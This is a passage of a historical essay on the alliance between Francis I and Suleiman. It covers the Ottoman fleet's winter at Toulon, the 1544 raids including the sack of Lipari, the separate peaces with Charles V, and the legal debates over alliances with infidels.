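Pay caused more trouble than food. Polin described the situation to Francis in a letter from Toulon. The printed text is dated 24 May 1544, but Francis replied on 30 March, so Polin must have written it earlier in March. He told the king that the sipahis, the sultan's cavalrymen, had come to his lodgings three times in one day. They shouted that he had brought them all the way from Constantinople and must now get them their wages, or they would have nothing to live on. He calmed them but expected to have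 to borrow money for them. He had also just handed over 6,600 quintals of biscuit more than he had promised, because Barbarossa's men would not give him an hour's grace.

Barbarossa had his own reasons to be angry. On 6 January Francis had assured him that the French army would be strong enough to satisfy him, but by March Polin had to explain that the king could not send it because of his "incroyable despence" ("incredible expense"). Barbarossa answered that he would go wherever Francis ordered, "bien ou mal acompaignez" ("well or badly accompanied"). But in a report in the Habsburg state papers, he complains that the king has not paid him, suspects the French of intercepting his letters to the sultan, and threatens to sail without permission. A Habsburg informant may have exaggerated this, but Polin himself later wrote that Barbarossa had been angry enough to think of seizing him.

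The crews seem to have behaved better towards the townspeople than these quarrels might suggest. Gamm writes that they had strict orders and that nobody reported any incidents, though this leaves out the olive trees. Martin du Bellay, whose brother had put Polin forward as ambassador, praised the Turks' behaviour in his memoirs. Bouvier considers this praise part of a French effort to defend the alliance.

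### A second Constantinople?

The most famous description of Toulon that winter comes from an anonymous correspondent in Lyon, who wrote on 21 January 1544 that "à veoir Tollon, on diroit estre Constantinoble" ("to see Toulon, you would think you were in Constantinople"). He meant this as praise, though later writers have often repeated it as if it were an expression of horror. He added that everyone was practising his trade and dealing in Turkish goods "avec grande police et justice" ("with great order and justice"), and he thought Barbarossa had served the coast well. He evidently supported the alliance, and he may only have been repeating what travellers from the south had told him.

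There is much less evidence that the Ottomans used the cathedral as a mosque. Gamm states it as a fact and imagines the remaining French hearing the call to prayer five times a day, but names no source. The story may be true, since thousands of Muslims certainly needed somewhere to pray and the largely empty town had a large church, but it lacks a witness. The consuls' complaint, as it survives, mentions olive trees and not the cathedral, and the council was still using a friary in mid-November.

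The claims about slaves are more serious. In *Europe and the Turk*, the historian Dorothy Vaughan described the Turks raiding French villages for rowers and selling the captives in Toulon's marketplace. Witzel rejects this as unsubstantiated and contrary to accounts from the time. He had a reason to dispute it, since he was arguing against writers who disliked the alliance. But he is probably right about the village raids, because the consuls would hardly have begun with olive trees if the Turks had been kidnapping villagers nearby.

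A trade in *foreign* captives is much more likely. The fleet had carried off people from Reggio and Villefranche, and its captains lived partly by selling and ransoming prisoners. Some of this business could have taken place in Toulon without a formal market.

Popular accounts also say that hundreds of Christian rowers died during the winter and that Barbarossa replaced them with local men. Crowded galleys bred disease, and many of the rowers were prisoners who had already spent a summer at the oar, so heavy losses would not be surprising. But the death toll is hard to trace to anyone who was there, and the story about the replacements has the same weakness as Vaughan's.

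Matrakçı Nasuh, an Ottoman artist of the period, painted the fleet at anchor in Toulon harbour, and History Today reproduces his work. The painting suggests that the Ottomans thought the winter worth commemorating, which the French generally did not.

### Raids and the price of Turgut

The fleet's main operation from Toulon was an expedition to Spain and North Africa. In his March letter, Polin reported that Salah Reis, one of Barbarossa's captains, and a nephew of Barbarossa had returned the day before with forty galleys. They had sunk a ship full of soldiers and captured three others. In his trial papers, Polin added that the raiders had seized some Spanish ports and forced Charles to divert troops he meant to land in Languedoc, on the French coast west of Provence. The letter is the better evidence for the ships because Polin wrote it the day after the galleys returned. The Languedoc claim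 is harder to judge because it appears only in the trial papers.

Popular accounts also describe attacks on San Remo and other Genoese towns on the Ligurian coast, but Polin's letter makes these doubtful, at least before the middle of March. Francis wanted the Genoese to lend him money and stay neutral, and although they had given him only words, the allies had so far spared them. Polin asked whether this should continue. He wanted the answer in writing because Barbarossa insisted on proof that he was sparing Genoa on the king's orders and not for reasons of his own. This was a sensible precaution, given the rumours about Barbarossa's dealings with Doria.

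In 1544 Barbarossa ransomed the corsair Turgut from the Doria family of Genoa, who had held him since 1540 and made him row in their galleys for part of that time. Popular accounts put the ransom at 3,500 ducats. According to *La guerra dei pirati e la marina pontificia dal 1500 al 1560*, a history of the papal navy, the fleet also extracted payments from Genoa on its way home. The ransom was a bargain for the sultan, because Turgut became the most dangerous corsair in the Mediterranean after Barbarossa died in 1546.

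In April the fleet got ready to leave Toulon, but it stayed near the French coast for almost another month. It probably went to Sardinia during this time, because Francis wrote in May of an expedition there to stop Spanish reinforcements from reaching Italy. In mid-April the French army beat Charles's forces at Ceresole, in Piedmont. Barbarossa took no part in the battle, though his fleet had made it riskier to send troops from Spain by sea.

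### The 800,000 écus

The usual figure for what France paid Barbarossa, 800,000 écus, comes from the memoirs written by Marshal Vieilleville's secretary. In this account, Barbarossa and his chief officers carried off more than that sum between them, and thirty-two treasurers spent three days in Toulon doing nothing but filling bags with one, two or three thousand écus each.

An écu was worth two and a quarter livres, so the total would be 1.8 million livres. Francis's regular income in the mid-1540s was probably between seven and nine million livres a year. If the memoirs are right, he gave Barbarossa a fifth to a quarter of a year's income, not counting the food.

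The scene is possible, since each treasurer could have counted the required 8,300 or so coins a day. But it fits poorly with Polin's March letter, in which he is waiting for one treasurer, begs the king to hurry him along, and worries about where to borrow in the meantime. French ships were also waiting for money before they could sail. Francis could have raised a large sum by late April, but he had just cancelled an army for lack of funds, and it is hard to see how he found 1.8 million livres in a few weeks. The figure may combine wages, gifts and supplies over the whole stay, or the secretary, who was arguing that Barbarossa had done little to earn the money, may have inflated it.

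Some writers call the payment a bribe to make Barbarossa leave. Gamm doubts this, because Francis owed Barbarossa money for the fleet's services anyway. That seems right, given the unpaid wages. Gamm also says that Barbarossa looted five ships in the bay for food because the promised provisions had not come. Polin's figures suggest there was no general shortage, and so does a Habsburg report from early March that Barbarossa was living on French supplies and saving his own biscuit. But Polin was on trial when he gave his figures, and a late delivery could still have led Barbarossa to seize the ships' food.

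The biscuit was in principle a loan. Barbarossa gave Polin letters for the sultan certifying what the French had supplied, and Suleiman promised to pay the merchants once the fleet was home. It is unclear whether he did. Even if he paid in full, France would still have borne the cost of the wages, the gifts and ten years of Toulon's hearth tax.

### Maurand's voyage

The fleet left French waters from Villefranche on 26 May 1544. Suleiman may have recalled it, as the Habsburg ambassador in France believed. Francis also had reason to want it gone, since he could no longer afford it and needed his troops in the north, where Charles and Henry VIII were preparing to invade. Polin went with the fleet to report to the sultan. Travelogues' *Itinéraire de Jérome Maurand d'Antibes à Constantinople (1544)* puts five French galleys in the convoy, including Polin's *Réale*. Historians have usually called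 Polin's voyage a ceremonial embassy, but Bouvier thinks he went under threat, and Polin did write that Barbarossa was taking him to Constantinople to account for what had happened.

Jérôme Maurand, a priest from Antibes, sailed with Polin as his chaplain and wrote an account of the journey in Italian, with sketches of the places he saw. Scamardì, in *How I portrayed it as natural*, regards it as an accurate chronicle. Bouvier (2007) points out in *Récits de voyage et représentation de l'espace* that travel writers no longer have the places in front of them when they write, and Maurand's account shares this limit. But Maurand was on the French side and had reason to play down what France's allies did, which makes his testimony about their victims more credible.

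His dates give the following route:

| 1544 | What the fleet did |
|---|---|
| 3 June | Reached Elba |
| 11 June | Took and plundered Talamone, on the Tuscan coast |
| 17 June | Took the castle on the island of Giglio |
| 25 June | Met Giannettino Doria's galleys off Pozzuoli; they withdrew to Naples |
| Early July | Began the siege of Lipari, north of Sicily |
| 11 July | Lipari surrendered |
| Mid-July | Reached Reggio, in Calabria |

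Polin also listed Port'Ercole, Procida, Ischia and Policastro among the places attacked. He claimed to have steered Barbarossa towards the emperor's lands and away from the pope's. The targets mostly support his claim, although the papal port of Civitavecchia was threatened.

Maurand's account shows that Polin had little control over anything else. Barbarossa chose where to stop and dealt with the inhabitants himself. When one castle surrendered unconditionally, he put everyone in it in chains. At Policastro he also chained a gentleman who had come to visit Polin with a present. Maurand wrote, apparently as a compliment, that Polin, "como sapientissimo" ("being very wise"), behaved as if he knew nothing about it.

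The attack on Lipari was the worst of the voyage. The historian Maurolico, who lived in Messina, wrote that observers on the heights there counted 144 ships approaching. The people of Lipari withdrew into their castle, a walled town on a cliff, and expected to hold out for a long time. Polin called the bombardment one of the greatest anyone had seen. After the surrender Barbarossa carried off nearly the whole population, and popular accounts usually put the number of captives between 8,000 and 10,000. Maurand, who was watching from the deck of a French ship, described parents and children weeping as they left their town for slavery, and compared their captors to wolves among lambs. Charles later paid to rebuild the walls.

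Polin's galleys left the fleet on 16 July and reached Constantinople on 10 August. In his trial papers, he wrote that the fleet did not pass the Strait of Messina until August and went on raiding Calabria until the end of September. Maurand's dates contradict the first claim, and Polin had left the fleet long before September. He seems to have overstated the campaign's length to his judges.

### Was it worth the money?

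Polin claimed that the raids of 1544 cost Charles and his subjects more than 200,000 écus a month in troops and garrisons, not counting the damage. At that rate, four months of raids would have cost them as much as Barbarossa supposedly took out of Toulon. But both figures come from writers who were arguing a case. Francis could also have had the raids on Italy without hosting the fleet in Toulon for the winter, because it had to pass the Italian coast on its way home anyway.

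Francis made more modest gains from the wintering itself. The coast of Provence was safe from Doria for eight months, Salah Reis did some harm to Spanish shipping, and Charles had to move troops to Italy more carefully in the months before Ceresole. These advantages mattered to a king at war on several fronts, and the correspondent in Lyon was grateful for them. But they were small for a fleet of this size, even without the scandal that Charles's propagandists made of the wintering. History Today's judgement that the alliance had little military success fits that winter.

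The allies had a better opportunity in March. Polin expected reinforcements from Algiers, Djerba and the Aegean, and told Francis that the allies could then split their fleet in two and even the weaker half would be stronger than the emperor's fleet. Francis had emptied Toulon and fed some 30,000 men for this campaign, but he could not pay for the army that was supposed to accompany the fleet, so he sent the fleet home at the beginning of summer.

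## How each partner made separate peace with the Habsburgs

Francis made peace with Charles without consulting Suleiman in 1529, in 1538, and again in September 1544, after Barbarossa had left French waters that May. Suleiman made his own truce with the Habsburgs in 1547. The alliance survived all four settlements, although the deserted partner was sometimes furious.

### Abandonment and entrapment

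In the 1980s the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that allies have. They fear abandonment, in which the partner changes sides, makes peace or fails to turn up, and entrapment, in which the partner drags them into a war over something they care little about. Snyder argued that guarding against one tends to make the other worse. A state that binds itself closely to its partner gives the partner less reason to leave but has more trouble staying out of its quarrels, while keeping its distance has the opposite effects.

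No military treaty between Francis and Suleiman survives, and neither had to defend the other's territory. Francis could stay out of the sultan's war with Venice in 1537, and Suleiman could ignore a French war when he was busy with Persia. There was therefore fairly little risk that one would drag the other into a war, though Francis's reputation suffered for what the Ottomans did. There was a much greater risk that one would abandon the other, because the alliance was vague enough for Francis to deny and for either partner to leave easily.

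Francis was the weaker partner and needed the alliance more than Suleiman did, but he left it more often, probably because Charles had more to offer him. Charles held Milan and, for a time, Francis's sons. He had much less that Suleiman wanted, apart from Hungary and the title of emperor, and he was not going to give up either.

Charles had good reason to deal with his enemies one at a time. Peace on one front would free money and troops for the other, so it made sense to offer one enemy better terms than that enemy was likely to win by fighting on. The offer also put pressure on the other enemy. If Suleiman heard that Francis was talking to Charles, he had to consider that he might soon be fighting alone and might do better to settle first. Charles could therefore gain even from talks that failed, as long as the other ally found out about them.

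### The Peace of Cambrai, 1529

Francis preferred to have his allies promise not to make a separate peace without promising the same himself. In October 1528 his chancellor, Duprat, concluded an alliance with an envoy of Zapolya, the sultan's client in Hungary. Zapolya promised to fight Ferdinand until Francis had his sons back, and to make no peace without French consent. Francis promised 20,000 écus at once and 100,000 a year. He could still make his own peace with Charles, as long as he stipulated that Zapolya would keep his kingdom.

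Francis came to terms ten months later, in the Peace of Cambrai of 3 August 1529. Charles let him keep Burgundy and agreed to return the two princes for a ransom. Francis gave up his claims to Milan and Naples and his sovereignty over Flanders and Artois, and agreed to marry Charles's sister Eleanor. According to Merriman, he also promised to join Charles against the Turks. Ursu writes that he sacrificed all his allies except Zapolya and the king of Poland.

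Suleiman was marching on Ferdinand at the time, and Rincón had recently set out for Hungary with 40,000 écus to pay for Zapolya's part in the war. The peace freed Charles's troops in Italy, which could have hurt the sultan badly, but Merriman points out that it came too late for them to help defend Vienna, which the Ottomans besieged from late September to mid-October. Suleiman failed there mainly because heavy rain had delayed his army and forced it to leave most of its big guns behind.

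Venice, which had fought beside Francis in the League of Cognac, had more to complain about. When its ambassador told the sultan's ministers about the treaty, they would not believe that Francis had abandoned the Venetians for so little in return. The ambassador then found Suleiman at Belgrade, as the sultan was returning from Vienna, and told him that the treaty was aimed at the Turks. Suleiman answered that Francis had signed it only to get his children back, which was largely true. Ursu thinks Suleiman may have got this explanation from Rincón.

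Francis tested the sultan's patience further. He ordered prayers, processions and bonfires throughout France to celebrate the Ottoman retreat from Vienna, and in 1530 thirteen French galleys joined Doria's attack on the Algerian port of Cherchell. Rincón visited Constantinople that year, and Charles's agents heard that he had gone to ask for an Ottoman attack on Italy.

### The Truce of Nice, 1538

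The failed campaign of 1537 left Francis facing a league of Charles, the pope and Venice, officially directed against the sultan. In May 1538 he wrote that Charles and the pope had collected a great deal of money for the war and would spend it on fighting him if the Turks did not come. He also hoped to get Milan from Charles through a friendly settlement, as Montmorency advised.

Pope Paul III arranged a ten-year truce at Nice that June, going back and forth between Charles and Francis because they refused to meet. Francis kept Turin and most of his other conquests in Savoy and Piedmont. In July the two rulers met at Aigues-Mortes, on the French coast, and declared themselves united like brothers. Francis promised to break with the sultan and join a war against him.

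In November Charles told the Germans that Francis had promised 2,000 écus a month for this crusade. That was about 4,500 livres, seven or eight times the roughly 600 livres a month Francis was paying Rincón, his ambassador in Constantinople.

Rincón had no official word of the truce until October, when he received written orders to explain it as best he could and to preserve friendship and trade. French merchants in the East had feared arrest or massacre, but Suleiman accepted Rincón's explanations, partly because of presents to his ministers. In December Rincón reported that the Ottomans were satisfied as long as Francis agreed to nothing that would harm them further.

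Ursu attributes this restraint to policy, which seems right. Most of Christendom was in league against Suleiman, and even Zapolya had made peace with Ferdinand in February, so Suleiman could not risk losing France as well. The truce had also done him little harm so far. In September Barbarossa had driven off the league's fleet at Preveza, in western Greece, without any French help.

Francis now offered to arrange a truce between the sultan and Christendom. This gave him a respectable reason to keep an ambassador at the Porte, since he could tell Charles that Rincón was working on Charles's behalf. The French also told Charles's ambassador that Suleiman had assured Marillac that he was content with the Franco-Habsburg agreement and would accept Francis as mediator. Ursu shows that the French invented this assurance, since Marillac had left Constantinople in May, before the agreement was made.

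In May 1539 Suleiman replied that he would grant the truce once Charles had returned all the lands he had taken from Francis. Merriman treats this as a lofty gesture of loyalty. It was also shrewd, since it revived the quarrel over Milan and the sultan gave up nothing. Ursu suspects that Rincón suggested it. Charles remarked drily that he was sure Francis did not have the Turk "en sa manche" ("in his pocket").

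### Milan as bait

In the autumn of 1539 Charles had to travel from Spain to the Low Countries to put down a revolt in Ghent. Francis let him cross France, entertained him lavishly and received him in Paris on 1 January 1540, expecting to get Milan in return.

Charles waited until he was safely out of the country before making an offer. In March he proposed that his daughter Mary marry the duke of Orléans, Francis's younger son, and that the couple inherit the Low Countries after Charles's death. In exchange, Francis would immediately give up his claims to Milan and Savoy. Francis replied in April that he would give up Milan if he could have the Low Countries immediately. The talks collapsed in June.

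Pellicier, the French ambassador in Venice, had already told the king that April that Charles was reluctant to part with Milan because doing so would weaken him and strengthen his enemy. Charles had held out the prospect of the duchy to Francis in the winter of 1535 to 1536 while he armed, and he did so again for almost two years after Aigues-Mortes. He could use the offer this way only while he kept Milan. When he gave it to his own son in October 1540, he lost his best means of keeping Francis away from the sultan, though by then he had dealt with Ghent.

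Charles also used the journey to try to turn Suleiman against Francis. According to a later French memoir, he wrote from Paris to foreign ambassadors and bankers in Constantinople that he and Francis were the best of friends and would fight only the infidel from now on. He meant the sultan to hear of it. In the memoir, Suleiman sends for Rincón, shows him the proof and says he is tempted to behead him. In another French manuscript, the sultan calls Francis ungrateful and light-headed.

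These stories may be exaggerated. Rincón wrote in February 1540 that the emperor's journey had upset matters only "un peu" ("a little"). But the threat itself is believable because, as Veinstein explains, the Porte treated ambassadors as hostages for their rulers' promises. Rincón's accounts also show that he was worried enough to give the grand vizier, Lutfi Pasha, robes worth 300 écus to "endormir" ("lull") him about the journey. He gave two other ministers robes worth 150 écus each.

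By June French envoys were back in Constantinople to renew the understanding against Charles, and the partners then drew Venice away from its alliance with him. Venice was tired of the war and badly needed its eastern trade. On 2 October 1540 Suleiman granted it peace in return for 300,000 ducats, several islands and two fortresses in Greece. Rincón had first tried to get the Venetians to join the Franco-Ottoman alliance, and when they refused, he still helped them get their treaty. The sultan told their envoy that he expected Venice at least to stay neutral and not to help Charles defend Naples or Milan.

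### Charles's offers to Barbarossa

Charles also tried to win over the Ottoman fleet through its commander, Barbarossa, who wanted Tunis back. In 1538, before the battle of Preveza, the two were in secret contact through Doria's side, but Charles would not abandon Mulay Hassan, his vassal in Tunis. Charles also wanted Barbarossa to burn any Ottoman ships he could not bring over with him. Barbarossa refused, and the talks broke down.

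They may have done more damage to Charles's league than to the sultan. Merriman thinks earlier events had ensured that the Spanish and Venetian ships would not work well together. At Preveza, Doria held back while the Turks attacked the Venetians. His reasons are unknown, but Merriman finds Doria's earlier dealings with the enemy suspicious.

Charles later raised his offer. In August 1539 Barbarossa recaptured Castelnuovo, a fortress on the Adriatic that the league had taken the year before, and Charles used the ransom of the surviving garrison as an excuse to reopen talks. He was now ready to give up both Mulay Hassan and Tunis, and perhaps to dismantle the fortifications of Tripoli and La Goulette. Barbarossa seemed satisfied, then suddenly broke off the talks.

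In one story, Rincón found out and told the sultan. Merriman thinks it more likely that Barbarossa had been fooling Charles all along to learn his plans. This is plausible. Tunis would have been a poor exchange for the sultan's support, since Barbarossa would have had to hold it against Suleiman with only Charles's word to rely on.

Charles tried one last time in 1545, promising to leave Algiers alone if Barbarossa left Tunis alone. Barbarossa turned this down too, and died the next year.

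### The Peace of Crépy, 1544

In the summer of 1544 Charles invaded France from the east while Henry VIII, his ally since the previous year, besieged Boulogne. Charles came close enough to Paris to frighten its people, but he was short of money and worried about the German Protestants, which gave Francis a chance to split his enemies. On 18 September French and imperial envoys signed the Peace of Crépy, by which Francis deserted Suleiman and Charles deserted Henry. Charles had written to ask Henry either to press on with the invasion or to let him make peace, but he concluded the treaty before the letter reached Henry.

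Francis agreed to give up Piedmont and Savoy and his overlordship of Flanders and Artois. He also promised troops against the Turks and, in a secret agreement, help in suppressing Protestantism, which would have lost him his friends in Germany as well. Charles dropped his claim to Burgundy and offered the duke of Orléans marriage to either his own daughter, who would bring the Low Countries and the Franche-Comté, or Ferdinand's daughter, who would bring Milan. Charles had four months to choose.

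According to Polin's trial papers, Francis had written to Barbarossa that he would never agree to peace or a truce with Charles unless the sultan consented and was a party to it. When Polin came back from Constantinople in mid-October with the sultan's friendly letters, he found the treaty already signed.

With Francis's separate peace, Suleiman lost the western front and any benefit from the fleet he had lent. His territory remained intact, Ottoman troops took two more Hungarian fortresses that year, and Francis never sent the men he had promised Charles. Even so, Francis had deserted him in the way Suleiman had asked Polin about in 1542.

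This time the anger at the Porte was harder to soothe. Suleiman found the news hard to believe. Gerard Veltwyck, whom Charles sent there as envoy in 1545, heard that the Turks had often talked of impaling d'Aramon, whom Polin had left in charge of French affairs. Veltwyck enjoyed French embarrassments, but French evidence supports his account of the general mood. Jean de Monluc, who travelled with Veltwyck as the French envoy, wrote that the Turks brought them in like prisoners. The grand vizier told Monluc that Francis had looked after the emperor's interests instead of the sultan's, and that Suleiman could also make peace to his own advantage without warning his friends.

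### The Ottoman truces of 1545 and 1547

Monluc and Veltwyck had come to arrange such a peace. Ferdinand needed a respite from the war in Hungary, and Francis needed to repair his friendship with the sultan without openly breaking the treaty of Crépy, so he offered to mediate, as he had in 1538. When the Turks asked Monluc whether he had brought presents to thank them for Barbarossa's fleet, he answered that Francis could send nothing finer than an ambassador from Charles.

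Charles expected a trick, so he secretly instructed Veltwyck to watch Monluc. If Monluc sabotaged the talks, Veltwyck was to tell the Turks that Francis had proposed the talks and had promised to help fight them if the war went on. Charles had used the same method in 1540, when he made sure Suleiman heard about his own friendship with Francis.

The Turks asked on which side France should appear in the truce. Suleiman might feel deserted if it appeared with the Christian states, but listing it with the Ottomans would place Francis, the Most Christian King, among the infidels. Monluc persuaded them to put France on the Christian side so that Francis could act as the truce's protector, and added a clause preserving the Porte's older friendships.

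On 6 October 1545, while they were still negotiating, news arrived that the duke of Orléans had died. His death ended the planned marriage, and with it the prospect of gaining Milan or the Low Countries. Francis now wanted the truce to fail and told Monluc to back out if he could do it without making Veltwyck suspicious. Monluc decided he could not and concluded a one-year truce. D'Aramon accused him of selling out to the Habsburgs.

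In the summer of 1546 Charles sent Veltwyck back, this time without asking for French help, because he was about to fight the German Protestants and wanted quiet in Hungary. Veltwyck brought rich presents and offered tribute for the part of Hungary that Ferdinand held. Suleiman was inclined to listen because he wanted to attack Persia. He had made peace with Ferdinand in 1533 before his previous Persian war, so Persia could draw him away from the alliance, much as Milan drew Francis.

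Francis spent the last months of his life trying to prevent the settlement, but he had neglected his embassy. D'Aramon had left for France just as Veltwyck was arriving, supposedly because the king had stopped sending him letters and money. When the two met on the road, d'Aramon said he hoped to return in time for them to have another drink together in Constantinople. Rüstem Pasha, by then grand vizier, concluded that nobody at the French court had a brain, since the king was neglecting his best friend over a quarrel between two servants.

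D'Aramon returned in April 1547 with a splendid retinue and a great clock from Lyon containing a fountain, which he valued at 15,000 ducats. He asked Suleiman to attack Charles through Hungary and send a fleet to North Africa. Suleiman said it was too late in the year and promised to attack the following year. In early May he wrote to Francis that he had sent a strong force into Croatia and ships to sea, and that his friendship would remain as constant as ever. But Francis had died on 31 March, and the news reached the Ottoman court on 8 May.

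In June 1547 Suleiman agreed to a five-year truce with the Habsburgs in return for 30,000 ducats a year from Ferdinand. This deprived France of the diversion Francis had asked for. The German Protestants suffered more, because peace in Hungary had let Charles concentrate on them, and he had defeated their main army at Mühlberg in April. Suleiman's letter looks insincere because he accepted the truce some six weeks later. Still, he can hardly have felt he was deserting an ally at war, since France had been at peace with Charles for nearly three years.

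### Why the alliance resumed

Suleiman was a steadier ally than Francis, though he also had fewer tempting offers to refuse. Ursu and Merriman are still too generous to him. Ursu blames the interruptions in the alliance on Francis's indecision and on Montmorency, and believes that a firmer king would have found Suleiman ready to sacrifice everything. Merriman writes that the sultan kept all his promises to Francis. But Suleiman turned from Italy to Corfu in 1537 and from Hungary to Persia ten years later.

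None of the settlements ended the dispute over Milan. Francis renounced the duchy at Cambrai but was planning to recover it within two years. The truce of 1538 left the question open, and the treaty of Crépy made the outcome depend on the survival of Francis's younger son, the duke of Orléans. Charles could have ended the dispute by giving up Milan, but the duchy protected his position in Italy, and he feared a stronger France more than another war.

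Charles also remained the chief enemy of both partners in the West. Suleiman still faced the Habsburgs in Hungary and the Mediterranean when Francis made peace, and Francis still had Charles's lands on nearly every side when Suleiman turned to Persia. Neither had reason to expect the other to stay on good terms with Charles for long, which made a desertion easier to forgive. Rincón told a Venetian envoy in 1540 that the friendship was like a ring that could not come off without cutting the finger. It was his job to say such things, but he had just kept the alliance intact through the emperor's visit to Paris.

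Neither partner could find a better ally. Francis tried Venice, the pope, Zapolya, the German princes and Henry VIII. Some were too weak, most had their own reasons to settle with Charles, and Henry eventually invaded France. Only Venice had a fleet to match Doria's, but it made peace with Charles soon after Francis deserted it at Cambrai, and it refused to join the alliance against Charles in 1537 and 1540. Suleiman had even less choice, because no other Christian king in western Europe had both the strength and the motive to keep fighting Charles. When Francis's son Henry II went to war with Charles in the early 1550s, he too asked for the sultan's galleys.

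## Christian outrage and the French defence

Each time Francis made peace with Charles, he promised to fight the Turks. He never kept the promise, but he could hardly refuse to make it, because a Christian king who helped the infidel against other Christians broke a rule popes had taught for centuries. Charles accused him of this for nearly twenty years. Francis and his writers replied at length, and some of them argued well. No pope condemned him, but the accusation still hurt France in 1544, when the German princes voted Charles an army to use against the French.

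### The impious alliance

In canon law, a pact with the infidel was an *impium foedus*, or impious alliance. Veinstein dates its formal condemnation to the ninth century, when the towns of southern Italy were regularly making such pacts. *Les traités d'alliance avec les infidèles* (Distefano, 2011) gives the example of Naples, which was tired of paying tribute to the Christian prince of Benevento and called in the Muslims of Sicily in 836. The Neapolitans kept up the alliance until 900, despite excommunications. Pope John VIII tried hard to end the practice, but it was still flourishing when he died in 882.

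The rule was narrower than the later outrage suggests, because churchmen treated different kinds of dealings differently:

- Trade was lawful, with exceptions. From 1179 the Church forbade Christians to sell Muslims arms, iron or timber for galleys. Jurists were still arguing about the ban in 1550, when the canonist Martín de Azpilcueta published a long commentary on it.
- Truces and peace treaties were lawful and binding. Pope Gregory IX denounced the emperor Frederick II for his treaty of 1229 with the sultan of Egypt, but he also held that Christians had to keep a peace they had made with infidels.
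- Military alliances were unlawful, and worst of all against other Christians. Even here popes made exceptions. Distefano notes that Gregory himself agreed to an alliance with a Muslim ruler against the Tatars, who were pagans.

By this standard, most of what Francis admitted was innocent. The Alexandria privileges concerned trade, and the truce of 1534 protected merchants. The offence lay in La Forêt's secret instructions for a joint attack on Genoa and Naples, and later in the siege of Nice, which Francis could not hide. French diplomats therefore had good reason to emphasise trade as much as they did.

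Lawyers had long discussed alliances with non-Christian rulers. Juan López de Segovia, a fifteenth-century Spanish canonist, wrote a dialogue on alliances between princes, and Tubau shows how far canon law shaped its arguments, including those about non-Christian rulers. Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, accepted trade treaties with infidels in *De iure belli* (1598) but rejected military alliances with them, so he would have opposed Francis's military alliance with Suleiman.

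The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius was more lenient in 1625. According to *Grotius's Doctrine of Alliances with Infidels and the Idea of Respublica Christiana*, he held that alliances with infidels were lawful in themselves under natural and divine law, though rulers should avoid them in certain circumstances. He also thought that Christian rulers owed each other help when an infidel enemy attacked. The general principle would have supported Francis's alliance, but the duty to help would have counted against it.

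### What Islamic law allowed the sultan

Suleiman had a similar but milder legal problem. The Ottomans followed the Hanafi school of Islamic law, whose jurists divided the world into the lands of Islam and the lands of war and expected a Muslim ruler to keep extending the lands of Islam. The jurists let him suspend the war by a truce if it had a time limit. Veinstein cites one authority who allowed four months, or a year, when the Muslims were strong, and up to ten years when they were weak and needed time to recover. A truce also had to be useful to the Muslim community, a condition stated by Ibrahim al-Halabi, a jurist of Suleiman's time.

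Suleiman was willing to exceed the usual limits on treaty length for friendly rulers. In 1533 he granted the king of Poland a treaty for life, although no earlier Polish treaty had run for more than five years. La Forêt's draft treaty of 1536 was also meant to last for life. By contrast, the treaty Suleiman granted the Habsburgs in 1547 was for five years.

Another rule protected infidels who came to Muslim territory with a safe-conduct, or *aman*, which lasted up to a year under Hanafi law. Any Muslim could kill or enslave an infidel who came without one. A capitulation extended this protection to all of a foreign ruler's subjects for the length of the sultan's reign, which gave European merchants secure legal status under Islamic law.

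Neither rule covered an alliance. Islamic jurists rejected alliances with infidels just as the canonists did, and Veinstein thinks this is why both courts avoided words like "league" and "confederation" and wrote of friendship and affection instead. In his view, a capitulation was the closest the two sides could come to an alliance treaty, because it let the sultan reward a political friend with privileges for merchants. This explains the capitulation of 1569 well, but it explains less about Francis's reign, when the allies planned wars together with no empire-wide capitulation in force.

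Suleiman's position was easier in practice because Charles, like Francis, was an infidel, so helping Francis against him harmed no Muslim. Ottoman religious authorities were more likely to object when Muslims might suffer. During the negotiations of 1569, the mufti, the empire's highest religious authority, opposed an article that could have made the sultan side with the French against the Muslim corsairs of North Africa. Claude du Bourg, the French negotiator, boasted that he had overcome the objection with great difficulty.

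The Ottomans had to face the wider question only in the 1760s, when Frederick II of Prussia asked them for a formal defensive alliance. One assembly of religious scholars found nothing against it. A second, under a new and hostile mufti, rejected it, partly because the classical law books did not cover the case. The two states did not sign an alliance until 1790.

### How Charles made his case

Charles argued that the Turks were the common enemy of Christendom, and that Francis had asked them to attack Christian lands and therefore shared the blame for what they did. In 1542 Charles sent word to the German princes that Francis and Suleiman were one and the same thing. Rodríguez-Salgado points out in *A masterclass in justification* that people normally used this phrase about Charles and his brother Ferdinand.

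Charles V's best evidence against Francis was letters that imperial agents had captured or copied. Popular accounts add that Charles's soldiers found cannonballs stamped with the French lily at La Goulette in 1535. That is quite possible, though ammunition changed hands easily in the Mediterranean. After Rincón was killed in 1541, when Charles most needed letters, he had none to show. His officials could say only that Francis knew what the French envoys were doing and had not stopped them.

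Charles also presented himself as the model Christian ruler. During the Tunis campaign of 1535, his secretaries wrote reports from the battlefield and told the recipients to spread them in manuscript, in print and from the pulpit. The historian Heinz Duchhardt called this the first systematic propaganda campaign of modern times and thought it isolated Francis. The Tunis campaign also inspired poems, chronicles and a set of tapestries after designs by Jan Vermeyen. These works mostly celebrated Charles, but people could easily contrast him with Francis, who held the title of Most Christian King.

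Rodríguez-Salgado argues in *No great glory in chasing a pirate* that Charles could confirm the news from Tunis but not control it, because merchants and ambassadors had usually spread it before his official reports arrived. She also argues that Francis turned to the Muslims because he was already isolated. Many Christians did not want Charles to win too decisively. The Venetians feared his power in Italy, and Henry VIII was reportedly delighted by a false rumour that Muslim forces had retaken Tunis.

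Charles made the most direct attack in two open letters to Pope Paul III, dated 28 August and 29 September 1542, and published the first in several languages. He complained that the pope was treating him and Francis as equals, like the father in the parable of the prodigal son, when Cain and Abel would be a better model. He blamed French policy for the fall of Buda and demanded that Paul declare war on Francis. His supporters also published pamphlets, including one written as if by a Frenchman and another that compared Francis to Catiline, the Roman conspirator.

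French printers also misled readers by reissuing material from the war of 1536 as if it were written for the war of 1542.

### The French answers

Francis first defended himself by saying that he wanted only trade and peace. In the autumn of 1534, he was entertaining Muslim envoys while burning Protestants for posting placards against the Catholic mass. French Lutherans bitterly resented the contrast, according to Portside's review of Noel Malcolm's *Useful Enemies*. The persecution also damaged his standing in Germany, where he needed Protestant friends.

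On 1 February 1535 Francis wrote to the German princes to explain himself. Guillaume du Bellay, later his governor in Piedmont, corrected the draft. Francis insisted on his right to make a truce or peace with the Turks and said it would benefit all Christendom. He also publicised a list of the embassies that other Christian rulers, many of them Habsburgs, had sent to the Porte.

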